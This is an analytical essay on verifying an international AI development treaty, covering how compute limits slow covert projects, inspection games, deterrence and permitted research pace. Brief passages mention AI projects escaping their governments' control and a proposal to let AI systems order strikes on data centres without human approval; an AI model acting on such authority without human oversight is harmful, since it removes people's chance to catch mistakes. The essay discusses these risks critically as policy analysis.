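The AI Futures Project has estimated how much a shortage of chips would slow research once AI systems do most of it. Its best guess in *Plan A* is that a tenfold cut in compute makes AI-driven progress six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5 to 8. If every further tenfold cut has the same effect, the relation is a power law:

slowdown = (compute ratio)^α, where α = log₁₀ 6 ≈ 0.78

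When the deal starts in the scenario, permitted research uses about 100 million H100e, 200 times as many as the covert project has. The formula gives a slowdown of 200^0.78, or a factor of about 60. The exponents at the ends of the interval, 0.54 and 0.90, give slowdowns of about 18 and 120.

This extrapolates far beyond what the group guessed, which was the effect of one tenfold cut. A 200-fold gap is more than two such cuts in a row, and the later ones might slow progress more or less than the first. Some experiments may not fit on the hidden chips. On the other hand, the 100 million H100e would belong to many companies, which would often repeat each other's work, so the total exaggerates their advantage. The AI Futures Project also compares the covert project with the leading companies before the deal, which would have about 30 times as much compute. That gap implies a slowdown by a factor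 of only 14, with a range of 6 to 22.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a different formula, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, adopts. In it, the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes people and AI agents. If the covert project somehow had as much labour as the permitted companies but 200 times fewer chips for experiments, it would advance 11 times more slowly. But AI agents run on chips too. If they did all the research in both the covert project and the permitted companies, the covert project would also have 200 times less labour and would advance 200 times more slowly.

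| Assumption | Slowdown with 30 times less compute | Slowdown with 200 times less compute |
|---|---|---|
| *Plan A*, low end | 6 | 18 |
| *Plan A*, best guess | 14 | 60 |
| *Plan A*, high end | 22 | 120 |
| Greenblatt's formula, equal labour | 5 | 11 |
| Greenblatt's formula, all labour done by AI on the same chips | 30 | 200 |

*Plan A*'s best guess lies between the estimates from the two versions of Greenblatt's formula, which is reassuring. But all of these numbers rest more on judgement than on measurement, because nobody has tested what happens when a frontier company loses nine-tenths of its chips.

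How long a hidden project would take depends on how long the same research would take without the slowdown. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the full scenario behind *Plan A*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, a year or two after the date of the deal, if the governments did nothing. If the unrestricted research takes one year, the best-guess slowdowns imply that a hidden project would take 14 years with the 30-fold gap and 60 years with the 200-fold gap. If the unrestricted research takes two months, the hidden project would take a little over two years and ten years, respectively.

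The group itself concludes that a covert effort would need more than a decade. It gives the scenario's hidden project about a 10 per cent chance of developing AI that outperforms the best human experts before 2040 without being detected. That figure reflects both the project's speed and the chance that inspectors find it first. More than a decade seems a reasonable central estimate for a project that makes its own discoveries, but a very short unrestricted takeoff would undermine it.

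These slowdowns all compare the covert project with companies that use all their research chips as they like, rather than with the permitted companies, whose chip use a treaty would restrict.

### Discoveries made on a few chips

Compute would matter much less if the important discoveries needed very little of it. MIRI's researchers have drafted a treaty that would leave clusters of up to 16 H100e unregistered. They cite a finding by Barnett, who works at MIRI, that about two-thirds of the AI innovations he studied needed less computing power than that. Barnett catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, that went into two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He used the original papers to work out how much hardware and how many FLOP each improvement had taken. The Transformer, the design behind almost every current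 language model, came from experiments on eight chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

Barnett could establish the hardware used for 23 of the 36 algorithmic improvements, and 15 of those 23, about two-thirds, used fewer than 16 H100s. The share is probably lower for the whole catalogue, because the 13 improvements with missing data include nine of the eleven that took the most FLOP. Each of those nine would have kept 16 H100s busy for about four months or more. A patient team could still have done the work with 16 H100s, and Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

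For a project with hundreds of thousands of chips, it hardly matters whether an experiment needs ten H100s or a hundred. The largest cluster in Barnett's catalogue had the computing power of about 480 H100s. Such a project could be limited by how many attempts it can make and by the compute needed to show that an idea works in a large model. Barnett's figures leave out most of this, because they cover published experiments but not the failures that came before them, and only some of the papers include a large-scale test.

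The FLOP behind a new published method also grew about 2.5-fold a year in Barnett's data, and if that continues, the median will be around 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. If used for nothing else, 500,000 hidden H100e would be enough for about 6,300 research projects of that size a year, compared with 1.3 million for 100 million H100e. After five more years of the same growth, the hidden chips would be enough for only about 60 a year. But researchers may have used more compute simply because they had more, so a hidden project under pressure could probably manage with less.

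A stronger objection to the idea that a hidden project could discover better algorithms with few resources is that those discoveries may improve efficiency less than expected. According to a widely used estimate, better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the source of this gain by removing improvements from a small model one at a time. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10, and others described in the literature for less than another factor of 10, so the total gain in small models was less than a factor of 100.

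Most of the remaining gains seem to appear only at large scale. When the researchers compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design, the Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the model sizes of 2023, they attributed 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes whose benefit depends on scale: the move to the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The extrapolation is long, since their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters.

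Barnett's finding and Gundlach's are more compatible than they seem, and the Transformer illustrates both. Inventing it took very little compute, but its full value showed only in models far larger than its inventors trained. A covert team could have an equally good idea using a handful of chips, but it would then have to pick that idea out of hundreds that look just as promising in a small model, and do the large training runs needed to turn it into a capability. This would be a serious handicap for a team with 10,000 chips. A team with 500,000 could do larger runs than any in 2025, so it would benefit from scale, though less than its permitted competitors.

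The worst case is a discovery that makes large-scale computing unnecessary. In the discussion that followed *AI 2040*, one reader argued that researchers who can communicate freely will probably find and publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another reader of *Plan A* put the computing power of a human brain at 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the same as one H100. Such estimates vary by orders of magnitude, but if that one is right, 500,000 hidden chips could in principle match 500,000 brains. The AI Futures Project thinks such a leap is unlikely, because people have long tried and failed to build brain-like systems. The chance is too small to plan around but too large to dismiss, and no power law would describe the progress of a project that made such a leap.

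### Copying instead of discovering

A covert project that can copy methods needs far fewer experiments. Suppose the permitted companies train a model with 30 times as much compute as the project can use in one run, and the project learns all their methods as soon as they find them. By the estimate Barnett uses, better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Since 3³ is 27, the project could match that model about three years later. With a 200-fold gap, it would take just under five years. This is much faster than the project could advance by itself. But it assumes that the new methods work as well in smaller runs, which Gundlach and colleagues give reason to doubt.

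Publication is the easiest way for new algorithms to reach a covert project. Google published the Transformer, and its competitors built their businesses on it. *Plan A* would make research public so that everyone could check it, and accepts that covert projects would get the algorithms too. It proposes that permitted progress come mainly from adding chips, which a covert project can't download. It also suggests rewarding researchers for methods that help only at large scale, which a small project could read about but not use.

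Stealing a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, is quicker than copying its methods, because the thief gets the finished model without a training run. A trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. In the *Plan A* scenario, the permitted companies stop building larger models until both governments are confident that they can prevent such thefts, a point they reach by January 2030. *Plan A* says the exact date matters little to the plan, but the governments must eventually be able to agree on whether theft is still possible.

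A covert project could distill a better model without a break-in by collecting its answers through ordinary customer accounts. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, based on thousands of Chinese military procurement documents, reports that the People's Liberation Army is already buying models distilled from American ones. Fortune (2026) found the practice partly reassuring, since Chinese companies that have to copy in secret to match American models are much less likely to overtake them. Likewise, distillation could keep a hidden project from falling far behind but would probably do little to put it ahead. How much capability distillation can transfer is uncertain, and the AI Futures Project lists better ways of limiting it among its unsolved problems.

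Once AI systems can do research, a covert project could add to its workforce by stealing or distilling a model. Secrecy limits the project to a few trusted people, and fifty engineers would normally make much slower progress than thousands. With capable agents, those fifty could do the work of many more. But the agents and their experiments would have to share the project's chips. Under Greenblatt's formula, progress is fastest when 55 per cent of the chips run AI researchers and 45 per cent run their experiments, so a project with 500,000 H100e would run its agents on 275,000 of them. The permitted companies could run the same model on 200 times as many chips, so a covert project with a stolen model would have equally good AI researchers but far fewer of them.

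### How quickly the assumptions move

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and its estimate was only 1.4 when it included other developers' models. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

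Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That would put the unrestricted process at the short end of the range considered above. It would also mean that a covert project starting in 2027 could use AI systems for much of the research from the outset, whereas one that started in 2025 would have needed people to do it.

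It is less clear whether the speed-up would carry over to a hidden site. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, and that this extra compute explains part of the acceleration, so that AI itself accounts for less than half of it. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that doesn't cover compute for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, a covert project that stole Anthropic's best model would get less than half of the benefit, because it couldn't steal the chips.

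The cost of using AI is falling even faster than research is speeding up. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. The price of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. Prices fall about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and 4.7-fold a year after two years.

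If better software accounted for the whole decline in price, 500,000 hidden chips could do as much work at a given level of skill after one year as 6.5 million could at the start. The real gain would be smaller, because prices also fall when competition reduces sellers' profits and newer chips reduce hardware costs, and neither would help a covert project. The figures also cover only the use of existing AI, not the training of better models or the research behind them. Even at the slower rate of 4.7-fold, though, any estimate of how many AI researchers a hidden site could run would be badly out of date within a year.

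Governments will also find it harder to tell where the frontier is when an agreement begins. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, even in models METR can test openly.

### Research in isolation

All of these rates come from an industry that was growing quickly and sharing much of what it learned. Gundlach and colleagues note that the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, and suggest that this growth, more than a steady flow of new ideas, may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms. If they are right, a covert project's algorithms might improve much more slowly than threefold a year, even with equally good researchers, because its stock of chips would stay the same or shrink.

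The project would also lose the help that open companies get. Customers find a model's faults, and their payments help fund the next model. New staff bring ideas from other companies, and outside researchers publish corrections. Engineers at a hidden site could read papers but couldn't ask the people who wrote them for advice. If the project spread its chips over many small buildings, large training runs would also be slower and harder to manage.

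Isolation has some advantages too. A hidden project has no customers to serve, so it can use all its chips for research, and it can skip the safety testing that a treaty would require elsewhere. Scarcity might make its researchers more inventive. Barnett expects people working under tight caps to run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas sooner and look for methods that suit small budgets. DeepSeek, which had to work around American export controls, is some evidence for this, though it could also draw on the whole published literature.

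If a treaty restricted permitted companies' research, they would make fewer discoveries, and a covert project would probably have less new literature to copy. After a few years, the project might have copied everything worth copying and have to rely on its own chips for further progress.

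## When would a state gain by cheating?

The slower a hidden project advances, the longer its government must keep the secret before getting anything in return. Suppose a successful project would be worth G to the government, and that it would lose L if inspectors caught the project in time to stop it. Both figures compare the outcome with keeping the agreement. If inspectors have a probability p of catching the project in time, cheating pays when

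(1 − p)G > pL

so deterrence requires

p > G / (G + L)

If G is 10 and L is 5, inspectors need better than a 67 per cent chance of catching the project. If L rises to 40, a chance above 20 per cent is enough. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio of G to L matters.

Here p is the chance of detection over the project's whole life. If inspectors have a 13 per cent chance of finding a project each year, roughly what chip smuggling suggests, they have a 24 per cent chance of catching one that takes two years, and L must be more than three times G to deter it. For a project that takes ten years, the chance rises to 75 per cent, and L need only be about a third of G. Anything that slows a hidden project therefore makes it easier to deter.

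### A game between inspectors and a government

The condition treats p as fixed, but inspectors choose how hard to look, and a government considering cheating will try to predict their choice. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at RAND, analysed this as a game in 1962, and Michael Maschler extended his work in 1966. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned some of the early studies (Avenhaus 2004, *Applications of Inspection Games*).

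A small example shows how such a game works. In a given year, a government either complies or cheats, and inspectors either make a thorough search, which always finds a violation, or stay at home. A search costs the inspectors 1. A violation they miss costs them 20, and one they find does no harm. For the government, G is 10 and L is 40. In each cell, the inspectors' result comes first:

| | Government complies | Government cheats |
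|---|---|---|
| Inspectors search | −1, 0 | −1, −40 |
| Inspectors stay at home | 0, 0 | −20, 10 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the government always complied, the inspectors would stop searching, and then the government would start to cheat. The only equilibrium is *mixed*, meaning that each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options. The government is indifferent when 10(1 − p) = 40p, so the inspectors search with a probability p of 20 per cent. The inspectors are indifferent when the expected loss from a missed violation, 20q, equals the cost of a search, 1, so the government cheats with a probability q of 5 per cent.

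Raising the penalty from 40 to 90 means the inspectors need to search only 10 per cent of the time, but it doesn't reduce cheating. The government still cheats 5 per cent of the time, because q depends on the inspectors' costs and not on the penalty. Avenhaus gets the same result in a version with false alarms.

Maschler showed that the result changes if the inspectors can commit in advance. If they announce that they will search 21 per cent of the time, and the government believes them, it would lose by cheating, so it always complies. The inspectors' expected loss falls from 1 to 0.21. A heavier penalty now helps too, because a lower promised rate of inspection is then enough to deter cheating. A treaty should therefore fix the amount of inspection beforehand, so that nobody can cut it after a few quiet years.

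In Dresher's own game, which *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) generalises, the inspectors have fewer visits than periods, and the government can count the visits. With one visit for two periods, and a penalty as large as the prize, the inspectors should go in the first period only a third of the time, because once they have used the visit the government can cheat safely. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI has this weakness because it allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. A government that received its twentieth in October would know that no more could come until January. Continuous monitoring would still cover declared sites, but challenge inspections are meant to find hidden ones.

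### After detection

How well the penalty L deters a government depends on how likely it thinks the others are to impose it. If L is 40 but the government sees only a one-in-four chance that they will, its expected penalty if caught is 10, and the detection probability needed to deter it rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. At the time, Washington was focused on detecting nuclear tests. Iklé developed the idea in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961). *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises and updates that article.

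Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response. A *restorative* response puts the injured country back where it would have been without a treaty, for example by resuming its own tests. He described the cheat's view of this as "heads you lose, tails we're even". L in the formula is then zero, and only a perfect detection system will deter cheating. A *punitive* response must leave the violator worse off than if it had complied, which requires the injured country to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. Iklé doubted that democracies would do this. They might not want to jeopardise more promising policies over a violation that had already happened, and he thought people would forget the violation too quickly for world opinion to help.

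Roberts found that, as of 2001, many states had complied with their agreements, but there were few cases in which anyone had brought a violator back into compliance without a change of regime. Nearly ten years of effort had failed to do so in Iraq or North Korea. Countries far from a violator took little interest, so Middle Eastern states did little about North Korea, and East Asian states did little about Iraq. However, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to shift North Korea's position during its nuclear crisis in the 1990s.

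A secret AI project might alarm more countries at once than an Iraqi weapons plant did, but the violator could be a great power. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China has accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to stop other countries from enforcing them. If so, better inspections would not solve the problem, because China would expect a small L even if caught. Other governments could reasonably say the same about the United States. If other countries made the obvious restorative response and resumed their own AI development, they would restart the race the treaty was meant to stop, so a cheat could expect them to hesitate.

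### Would a frightened government build AI in secret?

Some supporters of a strict limit think cheating is less of a problem, because governments frightened enough to sign such a treaty would be too frightened to break it. Scher and colleagues call the incentives to defect "illusory", since a race to superintelligence would leave every country worse off. Critics answer that fear only changes where governments set the limit. Two governments that consider AI very dangerous will agree on a low limit, but each could still gain an advantage over the other by somewhat exceeding it.

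In a simple model, both sides are partly right. Suppose each of two countries chooses a capability x. It gets a benefit of 2x from its own AI, plus 3 for every unit by which it leads its rival, or minus 3 for every unit by which it trails. Each country's AI also does expected harm of hx²/2 to both countries, where h measures how dangerous AI is. The best joint ceiling is x = 1/h. A country at that ceiling initially gains 4 per unit by exceeding it, whatever the value of h, so the critics are right that fear does not remove the temptation. But the harm grows as the country goes further, and the most it can gain by cheating is 8/h, which halves if h doubles.

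Whether a given penalty deters cheating depends on the size of the prize. Suppose inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of catching the project and the penalty is 20. When h is 1, the prize is 8 and deterrence requires a 29 per cent chance of detection, so the government cheats. When h is 2, the prize falls to 4 and a 17 per cent chance is enough, so it complies. Fear can therefore make mediocre inspections sufficient, though inspections are still needed.

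Whether cheating is worthwhile depends largely on how likely a government thinks its own project is to escape its control. Let r be that probability, D the loss if it happens, and G the gain if it doesn't. Even with no inspectors, the project is worth having only if (1 − r)G > rD. If G is 10 and D is 100, r must be below about 9 per cent. MIRI's researchers note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. If r were that high, the project would seem not to be worth having.

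But the calculation assumes that complying is safe. If leaders expect a rival to pull ahead and leave them 20 worse off unless they act, they will tolerate an r of up to 27 per cent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect this kind of reasoning in an AI race, and warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. By contrast, when Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

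A government can sign a treaty mainly to restrain its rival. Complying when it could cheat undetected takes more conviction, because its leaders must believe that their own project would be a mistake even if nobody found out. They may instead come to think that AI is dangerous in other people's hands.

Biological weapons are a discouraging precedent. Diseases spread, so these weapons endanger the countries that make them, and the United States gave up its arsenal unilaterally in 1969. The Soviet Union kept an illicit programme even though its leaders had good reason to fear the weapons and had joined the treaty banning them.

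The habit of keeping commitments still offers some protection against cheating. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures by 2001, and Roberts notes that presidents and senators would hardly have kept approving them if violations had seemed intolerable. Officials who take a treaty seriously may refuse to help violate it, or may tell someone about the violation. But Roberts also concludes that some states have signed agreements intending to cheat, and the other parties cannot tell from a signature whether a state intends to comply.

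### Leaders and laggards

The country that is behind has more reason to sign. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects China to find *Plan A* attractive partly because China is losing the race and an enforced tie would improve its position. For the same reason, China would lose more if its cheating ended the treaty and the race resumed.

Suppose a successful hidden project would be worth 10 to either country. If exposed, the laggard would lose 20 but the leader only 5, because the leader expects to do well in an open race. Inspectors would then need a 33 per cent chance of detection to deter the laggard and 67 per cent to deter the leader. The leader's hidden project would probably also start with more chips and better methods. On these numbers, with the United States as the leader, Chinese inspectors would have a harder job than American ones, although American politicians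 worry mostly about Chinese cheating.

The laggard has its own reason to cheat. Its small secret project would be irrelevant in an open race, but might overtake everyone if a treaty stopped the leader from advancing. G is therefore unlikely to be equal for the two countries, and either country could have the larger G.

L will also change after the treaty begins. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research organisation broadly sympathetic to the plan, argues that China would nearly catch up with the United States in compute and would learn the same algorithms, because companies would have to publish them. A few years into the deal, the Chinese government would have much less to fear from a new race, so the threat of ending the treaty would, on its own, have lost most of its force.

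### Secret programmes as insurance

Some governments would cheat without hoping to win anything. A government that suspects its rival might keep a small secret programme so as not to be helpless if the suspicion proves correct. Say it believes there is a probability s that the rival is cheating, and that facing a successful cheat without a programme of its own would cost it 100. If the programme would fully prevent that loss, it pays when

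(1 − p) × 100s > pL

If p is 20 per cent and L is 40, the insurance is worth having once s exceeds 10 per cent, which is not a high level of suspicion between the United States and China.

A secret programme started as insurance will look exactly like an attempt to win if a rival discovers it. The rival will then want insurance too, and two governments that both preferred the treaty may end up breaking it. Forethought describes a more urgent form of this problem, in which a secret project could reach superintelligence within a week, so a government that feared one might start its own first to avoid being crushed. Roberts worried about a slower decline, in which states publicly keep to a treaty while secretly developing weapons as a hedge. Other governments would see little to respond to until a crisis set off a rush.

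Heavier penalties are a poor way to deter a government that cheats out of fear of its rival, because it weighs them against ruin. Reassurance works better. If inspections of the rival lowered the government's suspicion from 15 to 5 per cent, it would no longer want a covert project as insurance, without anyone having to threaten it. Inspections also deter ambitious governments, but they serve either purpose only if each side sees the findings.

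### Denial and punishment

Strategists distinguish *deterrence by punishment*, threatening to make a violator suffer, from *deterrence by denial*, convincing it that the attempt will fail. In the formula, punishment raises L, while denial lowers G or raises p. Keeping new chips away from a hidden project is a form of denial, and it works even on a government that doesn't care about sanctions.

The MIRI draft uses both. An accused country must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the chemical weapons treaty allows. If an executive council orders a challenge inspection, the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. The council can respond to a violation by demanding more monitoring, taking away chips or calling for sanctions. As a last resort, any party with "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence in breach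 of the rules may sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. A country that withdraws must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it can still be attacked after it leaves.

This would be formidable against a small country. But the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and it orders challenge inspections by consensus, so either could veto an inspection of itself. In a serious dispute between them, unilateral action would soon be the only option left. Scher and colleagues cite precedents for such action, including the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025, but none of the targets had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

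Hendrycks and colleagues think deterrence could work without a treaty. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, a state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect them to sabotage its project. Rival states could start with spying and covert interference in training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities. The researchers argue that this situation already exists, because no one can defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground would take three to five times as long. They prefer cyberattacks to missiles and would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections.

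The paper's argument is strongest for enormous projects that everybody can see. A rival must find a hidden project before sabotaging it, and the paper overstates how easily satellites can detect undeclared data centres, since small sites can escape detection.

Secret sabotage also does little to discourage future projects, though it can delay the current one. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which helps hide the attack, so the victim may never learn that anyone has punished it.

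Threats that hurt both sides are even harder to believe. *Plan A* relies partly on each country being able to destroy the other's permitted computing if the deal fails. Forethought doubts that a wronged government would carry out this threat, because it would lose its own data centres too.

### Acting on mistaken evidence

False alarms make deterrence harder, because they reduce the reward for honesty. Suppose a compliant government runs a risk α of suffering the full penalty by mistake. As Avenhaus shows in a slightly more general form, the detection probability must then satisfy

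p > (G + αL) / (G + L)

With G at 10 and L at 40, a 5 per cent risk of wrongful punishment raises the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 20 to 24 per cent.

The accuser must also decide whether to strike. If P is the probability that the suspected project is real, a strike makes sense when P / (1 − P) is greater than the harm of attacking an honest country divided by the harm of leaving a real project alone. In the earlier example, the probability of cheating after an alarm was 64 per cent, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. A strike on that evidence is justified only if attacking an honest country would be less than 1.8 times as bad as leaving a real project alone. A second, independent alarm would raise the odds to about 28 to 1. If both countries have nuclear weapons, either mistake could be catastrophic.

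Leaders who believe that a rival's superintelligence would kill everyone will think nothing is worse than failing to act, so they will see even a 64 per cent chance that the rival is cheating as ample grounds for an attack. This belief makes governments less likely to cheat, but it also makes them more likely to bomb a country that hasn't cheated.

Governments have often been wrong about evidence of cheating, or unable to convince others of it. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia (the "Yellow Rain" affair), but failed to persuade many US allies. The Clinton administration bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and apparently could not convince critics that the plant had been involved in weapons work. Roberts adds that other governments may dispute American evidence because accepting it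 would oblige them to act. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to remove stockpiles of banned weapons, but its inspectors could not find them.

The MIRI draft requires an attacker to explain its action publicly and the council to review every attack, but the review could come after the attack. Forethought suggests that governments might eventually let highly reliable AI systems order the destruction of a violator's data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more credible because officials could not hesitate, but it would also remove the last chance for a person to notice a mistake.

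Governments can safely impose milder penalties on weaker evidence. Switching off a suspect cluster for a week while inspectors examine it does little harm to an honest country, so its rivals can demand it after a single alarm. When G is 10, a detection probability above 40 per cent will deter a government that expects a penalty of 15 every time inspectors catch it cheating. If the threatened penalty is 100 but the government sees only a one-in-ten chance that anyone will impose it, the detection probability must exceed 50 per cent.

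## How could the permitted pace be calculated from a hidden project's progress?

Deterrence may fail, so the parties need a pace they could accept even if a hidden project goes undetected. It must be fast enough to keep the permitted frontier ahead of the best hidden project by whatever lead the parties have decided they need, and slow enough to keep that frontier below the level of capability that people can handle safely.

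The safe level can rise over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that safety research and better institutions raise it at a steady rate. In their model, two rival companies run no risk if they stay exactly at the safe level as it rises. If either goes above it, both risk disaster, and the risk can grow with the distance. Pausing doesn't remove the risk until the safe level catches up. In practice, nobody knows exactly where the safe level is. The AI Futures Project expects developers to be able to control AI about as capable as the best human experts, and would stop development at a lower level if they couldn't.

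### A model with invented numbers

A simple model shows how the two conditions interact. It is only an illustration, and all its inputs are invented.

Capability is measured in years of pre-agreement progress. Level 0 is the permitted frontier on the day the agreement starts, and level 1 is what the companies would have reached a year later at their old speed. The permitted frontier then rises by r levels a year, so r = 1 is the old speed and r = 0 is a halt. The best hidden project starts L levels behind. It gains h levels a year from its own research and another kr from permitted progress, where k is the leakage. After t years,

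lead = L + (r − h − kr) × t

The lead holds only if

r ≥ h / (1 − k)

The formula divides by 1 − k because a fraction k of permitted progress also advances the hidden project. If k is 0.5, the companies have to advance two levels to gain one level on it.

In this example, L is 1, h is 0.1, k is 0.5, and danger begins at level 3. This value of h means the hidden project needs ten years to do by itself what the industry used to do in one. That is somewhat faster than the AI Futures Project's best guesses. The minimum pace that keeps the lead is h / k = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

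| Permitted pace, r | Change in the lead each year | Permitted frontier reaches danger | Hidden project reaches danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (halt) | −0.1 | Never | Year 40 |
| 0.1 | −0.05 | Year 30 | Year 27 |
| 0.2 | 0 | Year 15 | Year 20 |
| 0.5 | +0.15 | Year 6 | Year 11 |
| 1 (old speed) | +0.4 | Year 3 | Year 7 |

Under a halt, the hidden project takes the lead after 10 years but doesn't become dangerous until year 40. At a pace of 0.2, the permitted companies keep their lead, but they become dangerous after 15 years and the hidden project after 20. At 0.5, their lead grows, but they become dangerous after 6 years and the hidden project after about 11. Keeping the lead therefore leaves less time to make AI safe.

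A faster pace also adds little warning. At a pace of 0.2, the hidden project becomes dangerous five years after the permitted companies do. At 0.5, the gap is about five months longer, but the parties lose nine years of preparation. At the old speed, the gap is less than four years, because so much leaks that the hidden project also moves quickly.

A slower pace also gives inspectors more time. If a hidden project has a 13 per cent chance of being discovered each year, as chip smuggling suggests, about 20 per cent of projects would stay hidden for the 11 years they need at a pace of 0.5. About 6 per cent would stay hidden for 20 years, and fewer than 1 per cent for 40.

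The table assumes that the ceiling keeps rising after the permitted companies reach level 3, the dangerous level. If the parties stopped it there, leakage would stop too, and the hidden project would arrive in year 25 whether the companies had advanced at 0.2 or 0.5 levels a year. In this model, each level of permitted progress brings the hidden project's arrival forward by k/h, or five years, however fast the companies made it, so the arrival date depends on how high the ceiling goes. The pace determines how much of the 25 years comes before level 3. At 0.2, the parties have 15 years to prepare for level 3 and ten years at it before the hidden project arrives. At 0.5, they have six and 19. The slower pace is better if people still have to learn how to control such systems, and the faster one is better if they need the systems' help to build defences.

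If a smaller lead is enough, the minimum pace can be lower for a while. Parties who would accept a lead of half a level after ten years could advance at 0.1 levels a year until then, though they would have to speed up afterwards. Safety research raises the maximum pace. If it raised the dangerous level by 0.1 a year, a permitted frontier advancing at 0.2 levels a year would take 30 years to reach that level instead of 15. If it raised the dangerous level by 0.2 a year, the frontier would never reach it. The hidden project might still be dangerous at level 3 if its staff didn't use the new safeguards.

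All of this assumes the agreement survives. Astral Codex Ten considers collapse the biggest risk of going too slowly, and notes that the START treaties on nuclear arms lasted a few decades before Russian-American tensions over Ukraine ended them. If the agreement in the model collapsed in year 10, companies that had advanced at 0.2 levels a year would be at level 2, one year from danger at their old speed. After a halt, they would be three years from danger but would have no lead over the hidden project. A halt therefore leaves more time after a collapse, unless the permitted companies would have used their progress to make AI safer.

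### What leakage does to both conditions

The minimum pace depends heavily on leakage. When h is 0.1, the minimum is 0.125 if a fifth of permitted progress leaks, 0.2 if half leaks, and 1 if nine-tenths leaks. In the last case, the companies would have to develop AI at their old speed just to stay one level ahead, and would be in danger after three years. If all permitted progress leaked, no pace would preserve the lead.

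Cutting leakage eases both conditions. If leakage fell to a fifth, the companies could keep their lead at a pace of 0.125. They would then reach dangerous AI in 24 years instead of 15, and the hidden project would take 32 years instead of 20. Few other measures lower the minimum pace and delay both dates, but finding hidden chips does, because it lowers h.

Secrecy has drawbacks, however. When a reader proposed restricting what AI researchers may tell each other, the AI Futures Project replied that this would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that each government's inspectors would see the secret methods in the other country's companies anyway. If somebody discovered a very efficient algorithm, both governments would know it, and either could use it in a hidden project.

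The model also assumes, too simply, that leakage stops as soon as permitted progress does. A hidden project that starts a level behind still has a backlog of methods to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this by letting a follower close a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. In its main example, a rival country is six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from copying. There is less to copy as the gap closes, so the rival takes 12 months to catch a leader that stops.

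Suppose the hidden project copies in this way, at a rate of 40 per cent of the remaining gap a year, and still makes 0.1 levels of progress a year by itself. Under a halt, it catches up in about four years instead of ten. The permitted companies need a pace of only 0.1 levels a year to stay ahead at all in the long run, but 0.5 to keep the full one-level lead. At 0.2, the lead shrinks towards a quarter of a level and stays there. The two versions make different assumptions about what leaks, and real leakage is probably a mix of both. The estimate that a hidden project would take ten years to catch up under a halt should be treated as optimistic.

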